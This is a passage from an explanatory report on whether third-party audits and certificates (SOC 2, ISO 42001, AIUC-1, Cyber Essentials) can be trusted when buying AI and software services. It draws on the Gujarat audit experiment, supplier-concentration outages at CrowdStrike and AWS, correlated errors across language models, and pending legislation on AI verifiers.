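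| Back-check readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that only 41 per cent did.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Under the new rules, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit, so the drop was not due to better auditors.

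Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. One standard deviation of a common measure of water pollution was about 200 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

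Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because a plant can bribe its assigned auditor if there are no back-checks, and an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency if assignment isn't random.

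Increasing the number of government inspections had less effect. Preliminary results in the same team's policy report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), show that doubling inspections from two to four a year led to more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution. The team attributes this to the several steps that still remained between an inspection and punishment.

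### What carries over to software and AI audits

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. The incentive they studied also exists in SOC 2 and ISO 42001 audits, but some of their remedies would be harder to copy than others.

Back-checks would transfer best. A second accountant could re-examine 25 former employees' accounts that the first had tested. This would be easier than the engineers' work in Gujarat because computer logs, unlike smoke, can still be examined later. For an AI system, a second tester could rerun a fifth of the tests, but only if the vendor had kept the version that the first one tested. The vendor could still pay its own auditor.

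A low price can also be a sign of an incomplete audit. In Gujarat, audit prices below the cost of measurement suggested that auditors had skipped some measurements. A hospital could ask how many hours its vendor's auditor spent on the examination, and should worry if it was less than a week's work for one person.

Random assignment is harder because it needs someone with the authority to impose it. Gujarat's regulator could tell a plant which auditor to use, but no regulator does this for SOC 2. A group of large hospitals might impose it by accepting reports only from auditors it had assigned.

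Two other differences make the experiment a less certain guide. A pollution reading is a number that a second engineer can check against a legal limit, whereas a SOC 2 auditor judges whether the vendor's own controls are suitable. Two honest accountants may disagree about that, so a back-check would catch invented tests more reliably than lenient judgements. Gujarat's plants also had more to fear from a bad report than a SOC 2 vendor, which stands to lose only the customers who read it. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

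### Private inspectors in overseas factories

In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped behind locked emergency exits. Weeks earlier, private inspectors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions, which forbids locked exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes this case and examines what leads such inspectors to report more or fewer problems.

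One study covered nearly 17,000 inspections by a large auditing firm at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. When the supplier or its agent paid, inspectors reported an average of 5.9 violations, 8 per cent fewer than the 6.5 they reported when the brand buying the goods paid. Teams that included somebody who had inspected the factory before reported 4 per cent fewer violations than teams that did not. Teams whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses reported about one more violation, and teams of men and women reported 7 per cent more than all-male teams.

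Short and colleagues' study was observational, but they compared inspections of the same factory, so fixed differences between factories can't explain the results. They had no back-checks, so they can't tell how many violations the inspectors missed when the brand paid.

The effect of payment is much smaller than that of the new rules in Gujarat. One possible reason is that Gujarat changed who chose and paid the auditor, and added checks. The brands also decided which factories to inspect, so a factory that paid for its audit may have had less control over it than a vendor has over its SOC 2 audit.

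The finding about returning inspectors is awkward for audit firms because sending the same people is cheaper. Several managers told the researchers that inspectors who knew a factory worked faster. A SOC 2 auditor who returns each year has the same advantage, and may likewise keep looking in the same places. A summary of Short and Toffel's wider review, Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, reports that monitors also tend to be more lenient when they can sell the client other services.

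### AIUC's combined roles

AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents, does several jobs that other schemes divide among separate organisations.

| Job | SOC 2 | ISO 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the criteria | AICPA | ISO | AIUC |
| Test | Accounting firm | Certification body | AIUC runs the technical tests, and an audit firm collects the other evidence |
| Issue the result | Accounting firm | Certification body | AIUC |
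| Approve or review the assurance provider | State boards license accountants, and the AICPA runs peer review | Accreditation body | AIUC accredits the audit firms |
| Sell insurance to those who pass | – | – | AIUC |

The objection is that AIUC earns more by certifying more agents, can also sell insurance to the companies it certifies, and can make certification easier without any outsider's approval. It could drop a test that customers keep failing when it next updates the standard, which it does quarterly. It could also withdraw accreditation from an audit firm it considers too strict. None of this shows that AIUC has lowered its standards.

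AIUC's founders reply that insurance keeps them honest, because when a certified agent causes an insured loss, the insurer has to pay. Brundage and colleagues make a general version of the argument, calling insurers "natural principals" for auditing because they profit from measuring risk accurately. (Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC.)

The argument for insurers is sound but limited. An insurer loses money on a claim even if nobody blames the certificate, whereas a false rating harms only a credit-rating agency's reputation, and only if investors discover the lie. An insurer also learns from its claims which tests predicted trouble, while an accounting firm may never find out.

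How well this works depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear. Suppose a lenient pass earns it $40,000 in fees and premiums but raises the chance of a $1 million claim by 5 percentage points, which adds $50,000 in expected losses. If AIUC bears the whole loss, it can expect to lose $10,000 by being lenient. If other insurers bear nine-tenths of it, AIUC's expected cost falls to $5,000 and it can expect to gain $35,000. Those insurers would then have good reason to examine the standard themselves.

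Some harms would never lead to an insurance claim. A vendor might buy the certificate without the insurance, or the policy might exclude the kind of error that occurred. A patient harmed by a wrong note may never learn that an AI system wrote it. The hospital should ask who bears the losses, up to what limit, and whether the policy covers harm to the hospital and its patients as well as to the vendor.

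### How accountants review one another

Peer review provides some supervision of SOC 2 auditors. Under the AICPA's rules, an accounting firm that does SOC 2 audits must have another firm review the quality of its work about every three years, partly by reading a sample of its files. The firm under review normally hires and pays the reviewer, so the reviewer has the same incentive problem as an auditor paid by the vendor it audits. However, a separate body, often the state's society of accountants, has to accept the reviewer's report.

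A firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols in the programme, so a new firm that signs 30 reports a month could issue 540 before anyone outside the firm has reviewed one.

In May 2026 the AICPA warned peer reviewers about firms that rely too heavily on compliance software (*AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, Journal of Accountancy, 2026). If a firm's engagements all have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, they don't meet professional standards, and the reviewer should class them as "nonconforming". Reviewers often can't discover this from one file. They should ask how the firm uses outside software and whether it finishes its work implausibly fast. If the risk looks high, they may take several files, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's.

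This is a sensible response to template reports like those in the Delve leak, which can look plausible when read one at a time. If a firm copies half its reports from a template, the chance that five random files include at least two copies is about 81 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent if it copies a tenth of them. The new procedure should therefore catch firms that routinely copy reports much more often than firms that do so occasionally.

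A firm that does badly in a review may have to revise its quality procedures or let an outsider review its completed work. The AICPA also planned to start contacting the leaders of scheduled reviews in June, and it has specialists re-examine some reviewers' conclusions. State boards decide whether to take away an accountant's licence. A separate "SOC Quality Center", still under discussion in early 2026, would give participating firms a quality badge.

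AI evaluators such as METR need no licence, and no outside body routinely inspects their files. Brundage and colleagues describe a market of confidential contracts, in which developers take part voluntarily and have a lot of control over the terms. Even an evaluator that takes no payment may not get access to a developer's next model if it embarrasses that developer.

Eight organisations, including METR, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to coordinate on shared standards. Peer review would be difficult because the field is so small that many potential reviewers would be friends, former colleagues or competitors of the people they reviewed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating frontier AI, including 15 to 20 at Apollo Research.

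### Proposals to supervise auditors or pay them differently

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States created that non-profit body in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to decide who may audit listed companies, investigate auditors and fine them. The AI version would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor.

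The main difficulty with supervision is staffing, because a good supervisor needs the same scarce experts as the auditors, and waiting periods would shrink the supply further. The paper lists alternative sources of payment, such as insurers, industry levies and funds run by regulators, but recommends none yet because there is little evidence about them. The Gujarat experiment provides some evidence for a central fund, but only in combination with random assignment of auditors and back-checks.

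Britain has started with individual auditors instead. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered certifying audit methods and accrediting audit firms, and judged the market too immature for either to work well. It warned in its roadmap that certifying a method could imply a consensus that does not exist and make the method harder to improve. The government therefore backed a consortium to develop AI assurance as a profession. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that the consortium launched in June 2026. In its first year it is due to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills auditors need and map the information clients should give them.

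Better skills would help, since trained factory inspectors reported more violations. But the auditors in Gujarat had degrees, were regularly recertified and could keep a client only for a limited time, and they still falsely cleared 29 per cent of readings. The consortium's first-year plan does not address who pays the assurance provider.

American proposals go further, but few of them were law at the last report:

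- **Illinois** passed a bill, SB 315, that requires independent audits. California and New York have similar laws on frontier models without that requirement. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), written in June, expected the governor to sign it soon.
- **The Great American AI Act** would require large developers to undergo audits twice a year by state-licensed "independent verification organisations" and would shield those organisations from some liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Members of the House of Representatives released it as a discussion draft on 4 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) records.
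- **The FRONTIER Act** would create a federal regulator in the Commerce Department. Its sponsor has revised it since the July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) reports that it was not law as of 4 December.
- **New York** has a bill, A. 11636, under which a state office would accredit verifiers and could revoke their accreditation. The text on the New York State Senate site also lets the office bar verifiers' staff from taking jobs at frontier developers for a time.
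- **California's** SB 813 would have given companies some protection from liability if they volunteered for certification. It stalled in 2025, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). In June 2026 its sponsor was amending it to fit with another bill, AB 1405, as MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported.
- **Virginia** has ordered a study. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for recommendations, including whether licensing verifiers is feasible if the study favours using them.

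Three of the proposals, compared in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, also differ on what should follow a bad finding. The Great American AI Act would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or deter one, while OpenAI's blueprint would give the government only an advisory role. The difference matters because, in Gujarat, the plants that risked the harshest penalties made most of the pollution reductions.

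Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations, wants the builder, the tester and the standard-setter to be "three separate entities", a condition AIUC would not meet. But Fathom also wants verifiers to compete for business, and if developers can choose among them, verifiers again have an incentive to be lenient. A licensing office would have to compare verifiers' results and remove those that pass nearly everybody. If a licence from any state were enough, verifiers could apply in the least demanding state.

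The liability shield has a similar drawback. A verifier that nobody can sue loses less from a false pass, so concern for its reputation has to provide more of the incentive to be careful. The argument for a shield is that few firms would accept the job if one missed catastrophe could bankrupt them. A compromise would be to protect verifiers that make honest mistakes but not those that skip the tests.

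Licensing can remove dishonest testers, but even a well-paid, independent verifier learns little from a poor test. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still very hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

Most of these American bills concern the developers of the most powerful models, so they would do little about the accounting firm that audits the hospital's vendor. For that firm, the most relevant idea on Brundage and colleagues' list is to have business customers pay. If each of Viz.ai's 2,000 hospitals contributed $100 a year, they would have $200,000 to hire an auditor they chose or to recheck the work of the vendor's auditor. But a hospital that contributed nothing would benefit just as much, so a trade association or an insurer would probably have to collect the money.

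## Dependence on a few vendors and a few auditors

If 2,000 hospitals shared the cost of an auditor, the vendor would have less influence over the auditor, but any mistake the auditor made would affect all 2,000 at once. Hospitals already run a similar risk with their suppliers, because many AI vendors rent models and servers from the same few companies, and some get their audits from the same few firms.

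### How few suppliers there are

The hospital's vendor probably uses a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI and runs its software on AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. AWS is the world's largest cloud provider, according to DW. Financial regulators in the European Union have unusually good information about this dependence because banks and insurers must keep registers of their technology contracts. The regulators used those registers to designate only 19 technology companies as critical to the EU's financial sector, HSF Kramer reports.

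A few of the dozens of compliance platforms are much bigger than the rest. Asplund (2026), in *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, estimates that Vanta's annual recurring revenue reached $300 million in April 2026, up about 69 per cent in a year. Asplund's older figures for two competitors are $98 million for Drata in January 2025 and $9 million for Oneleet in September 2025. Vanta's growth rate implies revenue of about $178 million in April 2025, a little less than twice Drata's January figure.

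The AI certification schemes are new and have few auditors. Schellman, AIUC-1's first auditor, was also the first certification body that ANAB accredited for ISO 42001 (Schellman, 2026). Coalfire received provisional accreditation for AIUC-1 in May 2026 (Coalfire, 2026), and Sensiba received full accreditation six months later. Clients of all three firms still depend on AIUC's own tests.

Delve's clients were an extreme case, since over 99 per cent of them used one of two audit firms by deepdelver's estimate. After the leak, Delve reportedly moved most of its ISO 27001 work to a third firm, Glocert. If so, many clients would still have shared an auditor after the change.

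### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. More than 8 million Windows computers began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The outage hit airlines and banks, among others, and ISACA cites an estimate of almost $10 billion in damage.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. CrowdStrike's software looks for signs of an attack using rules, which arrive in separate files between software releases. One type of rule had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for five months because the test cases and the early rules accepted anything in the last field, so the software never had to read a 21st value. A rule in the July file did use that field, and the software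 read past the end of its data and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it was designed on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike then sent the file out without first trying it on a small group of customers.

Microsoft's hardware laboratory programme certified each new release of CrowdStrike's software, using the latest rule files available at the time. But CrowdStrike could send new rule files between certifications because they counted as configuration data rather than code. A vendor does much the same thing when it edits its AI assistant's instructions after an audit.

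CrowdStrike's *Trust Center* now offers customers SOC 2 Type II reports on security and availability and a business continuity certificate. Such an audit would probably not have caught the problem, because an auditor who sampled the July file would have seen that it had passed its check. To find the wrong assumption, the auditor would have had to examine the checker itself. A customer worried about a repeat would learn more from the staged rollouts CrowdStrike introduced afterwards than from the ISO 42001 certificate CrowdStrike (2026) announced in January.

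These documents also don't measure how many companies a supplier's failure would affect at once. A supplier with ten customers and one with ten thousand can have the same controls and get the same audit opinion, although a failure at the second would do far more damage.

The Cloud Security Alliance argues that customers with a proper change management process could have limited the spread of the update. This is only partly fair, because CrowdStrike gave customers more control over when they received such updates only after the failure. Some victims weren't customers. Forvis Mazars (2024) points out that a company without CrowdStrike could still suffer if an important vendor used it, and that vendors may refuse to reveal which security software they run. A hospital could therefore depend on CrowdStrike without knowing it.

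### The Amazon Web Services outage

Fifteen months later, AWS had a long outage in northern Virginia. Programs find AWS's DynamoDB database by looking up its internet addresses, which three independent copies of an AWS program keep up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of the copies interfered with each other on the night of 19 October 2025. One was running unusually slowly and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up. This left the database with no addresses, and AWS's automation couldn't repair the damage.

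Engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had a bigger backlog than it could handle, and AWS had no established procedure for that situation. Disruption continued until the following afternoon, about fourteen and a half hours after it began. The website DownDetector received more than 11 million reports of problems at over 2,500 companies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The AI company Perplexity was among those that blamed AWS for their own disruption, according to Business Insurance's *Amazon’s AWS struggles to recover after major outage disrupts apps, services worldwide*.

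Servers that were already running stayed up, so a vendor that didn't use DynamoDB or need new servers might have noticed little. Choosing another region didn't always help, because some customers elsewhere couldn't sign in or query their data. A vendor that promises 99.9 per cent uptime is allowed less than nine hours of downtime a year, so one outage of this length could break the promise.

An audit before October could have checked AWS's backups and recovery plans, but it probably wouldn't have found a timing fault that AWS's own engineers didn't know about. The SOC 2 report for April 2025 to March 2026 covers the date of the outage, so customers can read what AWS and its auditor wrote about it.

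A shared host can also make a backup vendor much less useful. Suppose two vendors are each offline for ten hours a year. If their failures are independent, they will be offline at the same time for about 40 seconds a year. But if the same AWS outages cause eight of each vendor's ten hours, they will be offline at the same time for at least eight hours. The hospital would not learn this from two clean SOC 2 reports unless it compared the lists of suppliers in them.

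### Different products that make the same mistakes

Two AI products can also make the same mistake at the same time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among the 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the models had chosen wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

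Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. The number of shared mistakes can still fall as models improve, because better models make fewer mistakes overall, but the mistakes that remain are harder to catch by asking a second model.

Later work also found strong overlap in models' errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

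Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each of 20 employers ranked the same applicants and interviewed its top quarter. If the employers had ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75^20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so error may not explain the whole gap. But a bias audit of each employer's tool would not show that the same people were being rejected everywhere.

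This affects AI testing too, because a tester may use one model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, since it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. A buyer whose vendor reports hundreds of passed tests should ask whether people or a model graded them.

Using a judge from another developer seems an obvious remedy, but it may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on true and false claims. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with a second method of reading the models' judgements it rose slightly. Their formula for that share helps explain why:

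shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the hospital's assistant accepts 10 per cent of false claims and a checking model accepts 5 per cent. With a correlation of 0.36, about 2.9 per cent of false claims get past both. Switching to an equally accurate checker from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, reduces this to 2.2 per cent. Keeping the original family and halving the checker's error rate instead reduces it to 1.9 per cent. So a hospital shouldn't choose a less accurate checker merely because another company made it.

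### One auditor behind a hundred reports

Suppose a hospital group has 100 suppliers, and each one's audit report has a 2 per cent chance of being worthless. On average, two of the reports will be worthless. That average is the same whether the suppliers use 100 unconnected auditors or a single auditor with a 2 per cent chance of failing on every report, but the risks are very different:

| | 100 independent auditors | One shared auditor |
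|---|---|---|
| Average number of worthless reports | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one is worthless | 87% | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 are worthless | Practically zero | 2% |

A shared auditor is safer when a single bad supplier could ruin the group, as in the chain of five companies behind the hospital's note. A group that can cope with a few bad suppliers but not with a hundred should prefer separate auditors.

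Real auditors fall between these extremes. A firm might test laptops badly and cloud settings well, or have one careless team. Separate audit firms can also share an error if they rely on the same compliance platform. If the platform misreads a setting and wrongly shows that every client has multi-factor login, the clients' auditors may all accept the false evidence.

A shared failure also takes longer to repair. A supplier with one bad report can hire another auditor within weeks, but a hundred suppliers needing new reports at once would compete for the same few auditors. Asplund expects established platforms such as Vanta to gain from the Delve affair as Delve's customers redo their certifications. The affair may therefore leave the market more concentrated.

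The same firm can also issue several of a vendor's reports and certificates. Schellman offers SOC reports, ISO certificates, PCI DSS assessments and FedRAMP assessments, and presents this as a way to meet several requirements through one assessor. That saves the vendor from answering the same questions four times, but the hospital shouldn't treat the four documents as independent opinions.

### Why large vendors refuse individual audits

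A hospital that distrusts a certificate could ask to examine the vendor directly. A large vendor will usually refuse, and for a fair reason. If each of Viz.ai's 2,000 hospitals sent an auditor for one week a year, Viz.ai would be hosting about 38 auditors at any time.

The hospital also has little to bargain with. If it pays $25,000 a year to a vendor that earns $50 million, it accounts for 0.05 per cent of the vendor's revenue. A start-up with four customers might let the hospital watch its tests, because losing a quarter of its income would hurt. The hospital usually has no contract with the model developer. Threatening to leave works only if another supplier offers better terms, and with so few suppliers there may not be one.

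For a small deployer, the certificate is often the only evidence available. The vendor is also under less pressure to get a better one, since customers who dislike its scope have no other vendor to switch to. Large customers and governments can demand more evidence.

### Direct supervision of critical providers

The EU gave its financial regulators that power through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. They can supervise technology companies that the financial sector can't easily do without. They chose 19 companies based on how much damage a failure would do, whether the company supported essential functions, and how easily customers could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). SOC 2 and ISO 42001 auditors don't have to assess these factors across the market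 as a whole.

The supervisors can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations, with financial penalties in some circumstances. According to Morgan Lewis (2025), they can examine a provider's security, incident reporting and use of subcontractors. Unlike SOC 2 auditors, they don't depend on the provider for repeat business.

The first annual report under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). In November 2026 the European Central Bank warned that an incident at one major supplier could affect many banks. About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks had started at a third party (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*).

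It is less certain that the supervisors can do the job. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts their number at about 30, or fewer than two for each designated company. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

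OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). DORA lets companies volunteer, and some AI companies have expressed interest, but there is no timetable. Britain has a similar regime, and its regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate with the EU's.

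In a November 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, warned about dependence on a small number of AI suppliers. It also warned that if many firms used similar models and data, they might make the same trading or lending decisions at once, a financial version of the shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured.

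DORA gives hospitals no rights. They might still benefit if supervisors made AWS fix a weakness, because hospitals and banks use many of the same AWS services. But the supervisors check whether services stay secure and available for finance, and are unlikely to ask whether a model invents drug names.

### Why a large supplier may still be the better choice

A big company can afford protection that a small one can't. AWS found the source of its outage within 50 minutes, in the middle of the night, and switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could be fixed. It also published a detailed explanation, as it has committed to do after major failures, and it keeps these summaries available for at least five years. CrowdStrike had about 99 per cent of its customers' Windows software back online within ten days, and hired two outside companies to review its code. Few small vendors could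 respond this way, though sending an update to every customer at once was a basic mistake for a security company of CrowdStrike's size.

Suppose a hospital group can keep its records with one large host, which has a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach each year, or divide them equally among ten small hosts, which have a 3 per cent chance each. With the small hosts, the group has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one breach a year and loses three times as many records on average, but is very unlikely to lose them all at once. On these figures, the large host is the better choice unless losing all the records together would be more than 30 times as bad as losing a tenth of them.

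A factor of 30 seems too high for stolen records, but it might not be for an outage, because hospitals depend on one another in emergencies. If one hospital's records system fails, ambulances can take patients to the next hospital, but if every hospital in the city uses the same system, there may be nowhere to send them. A note-drafting assistant is much less critical, since doctors can type their own notes for a day.

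## Whether certified suppliers fail less often

The breach rates in that comparison of hosts are only illustrative. A real hospital can rarely find out how often a supplier fails, so it treats a certificate as evidence. The value of that evidence depends on how often bad suppliers get certified, as well as how often good ones do.

### How far a certificate should change the estimate

Suppose 700 of 1,000 suppliers are sound, meaning that they meet the criteria, and 95 per cent of those get certified, which makes 665. If 40 per cent of the 300 unsound suppliers also pass, they add another 120. A hospital that picks one of the 785 certified suppliers then has an 85 per cent chance of getting a sound one (665 / 785), up from 70 per cent. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

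P(sound | certified) = P(certified | sound) × P(sound) / [P(certified | sound) × P(sound) + P(certified | unsound) × P(unsound)]

Here P(certified | sound) is the share of sound suppliers that get certified, and the other terms work the same way. The result changes a great deal with the share of unsound suppliers that pass:

| Unsound suppliers that pass | Chance that a certified supplier is sound | Chance that an uncertified supplier is sound |
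|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 11% |
| 40% | 85% | 16% |
| 95% | 70% | 70% |

In the last row the certificate tells the hospital nothing, because sound and unsound suppliers are equally likely to have one.

Uncertified suppliers look so bad in the right-hand column only because the example assumes that nearly every sound supplier gets certified. Many small companies with good security may not want to pay for an audit. If only half of the sound suppliers and 40 per cent of the unsound ones held certificates, 74 per cent of certified suppliers would be sound, compared with 66 per cent of uncertified ones.

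High false pass rates are plausible. All six scanners in the payment card experiment passed a shop that still had serious flaws. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the plants passed 93 per cent of them for airborne particles when only 41 per cent met the limit, so the auditors must have passed at least 88 per cent of the plants that broke it. With a false pass rate of 88 per cent, a certificate would raise the hospital's estimate from 70 to 72 per cent.

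Even sound suppliers have breaches. If 2 per cent of sound suppliers and 8 per cent of unsound ones have a serious breach each year, and 30 per cent of suppliers are unsound, a supplier picked at random has a 3.8 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year. For a certified supplier, the chance is 2.9 per cent if unsound suppliers obtain the certificate 40 per cent of the time, and 2.1 per cent if they obtain it 5 per cent of the time. Differences this small are hard to detect without data on many suppliers.

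### Privacy seals on websites

A certificate can even be a bad sign. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million popular websites with and without privacy seals. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year. Edelman judged the sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up to each site with a fresh email address to count the junk mail, and installed the site's downloads to look for spyware. (He sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed.)

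| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones, so seeing the seal was a reason to trust a site slightly less. The difference could arise because complicated sites have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and are also more likely to buy a seal. When Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the difference was smaller but still statistically significant.

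Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites have good reason to want a seal, and TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' self-assessments. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything in response. Its membership also seems to have become less trustworthy. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006, though Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.

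TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because a certifier that attracts bad sites can improve them and still end up with worse sites than average. Edelman's data don't show what the sites were like before they applied. SiteAdvisor also penalised behaviour that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending large numbers of emails, so some of these sites may have earned their seals because the rules didn't cover what visitors cared about.

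The BBBOnLine seal had stricter requirements, including membership of a local Better Business Bureau, and its sites did better than average, with only three of 287 untrustworthy. But a result that good would occur about 7 per cent of the time even if BBBOnLine sites were no better than others. Among complicated sites, Edelman estimates that those with the seal did worse, though that could also be chance. The scheme was slow, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants.

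### Cyber Essentials and its insurance figure

The most striking figure in favour of certification comes from Cyber Essentials, a scheme the British government launched in 2014. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes a self-assessment, which a certification body checks. The Plus certificate also requires independent tests.

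Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says certified organisations are 92 per cent less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. In a 2024 speech published by the UK government, a minister cited this figure as proof that the scheme works.

The data came from the insurer behind the free policy that accompanies certification. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, reports an earlier figure of 80 per cent fewer claims in 2022. It compares certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same policy, which rules out differences in cover but leaves other problems:

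- **Who takes the policy.** A certified British organisation with turnover under £20 million can have £25,000 of cover at no extra cost. An uncertified one has to get the policy some other way, perhaps because it expects trouble.
- **Where they claim.** Some certified organisations already have larger policies and may claim on those instead. Others may forget about the free one.
- **Whom the insurer accepts.** If the insurer turns away the riskiest uncertified applicants, those that remain will look safer than uncertified organisations in general. That would make certification look less useful than it is.

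Bias could explain the whole 92 per cent only if uncertified organisations were about 12 times as likely to claim for reasons unrelated to certification. If certified organisations would have made a quarter as many claims as uncertified ones even without certification, the 92 per cent figure implies that certification cut their claims by 68 per cent, while the 2022 figure implies a cut of only 20 per cent. The scheme probably helps, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

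Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. It chose not to count successful attacks, because they may be rare and organisations may not admit to them. Among certificate holders, 82 per cent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations without certificates were similarly confident about their own security, which Pye Tait attributed to probable overconfidence. The certificate holders were not a random sample, because many received the survey through the bodies that had certified them.

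The survey question closest to the hospital's was whether organisations had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers. Of the 315 that answered, 8 per cent said yes, 35 per cent said no and 57 per cent couldn't tell. This is little support for the minister's claim, in the same speech, that organisations that require the certificate from third parties have fewer third-party incidents.

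The evidence for the controls themselves is better. The evaluation cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the five controls mitigated 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet. A supplier with the controls in place should therefore be much safer against simple attacks, but the study doesn't show how many certified suppliers have them.

### Why good security can look harmful

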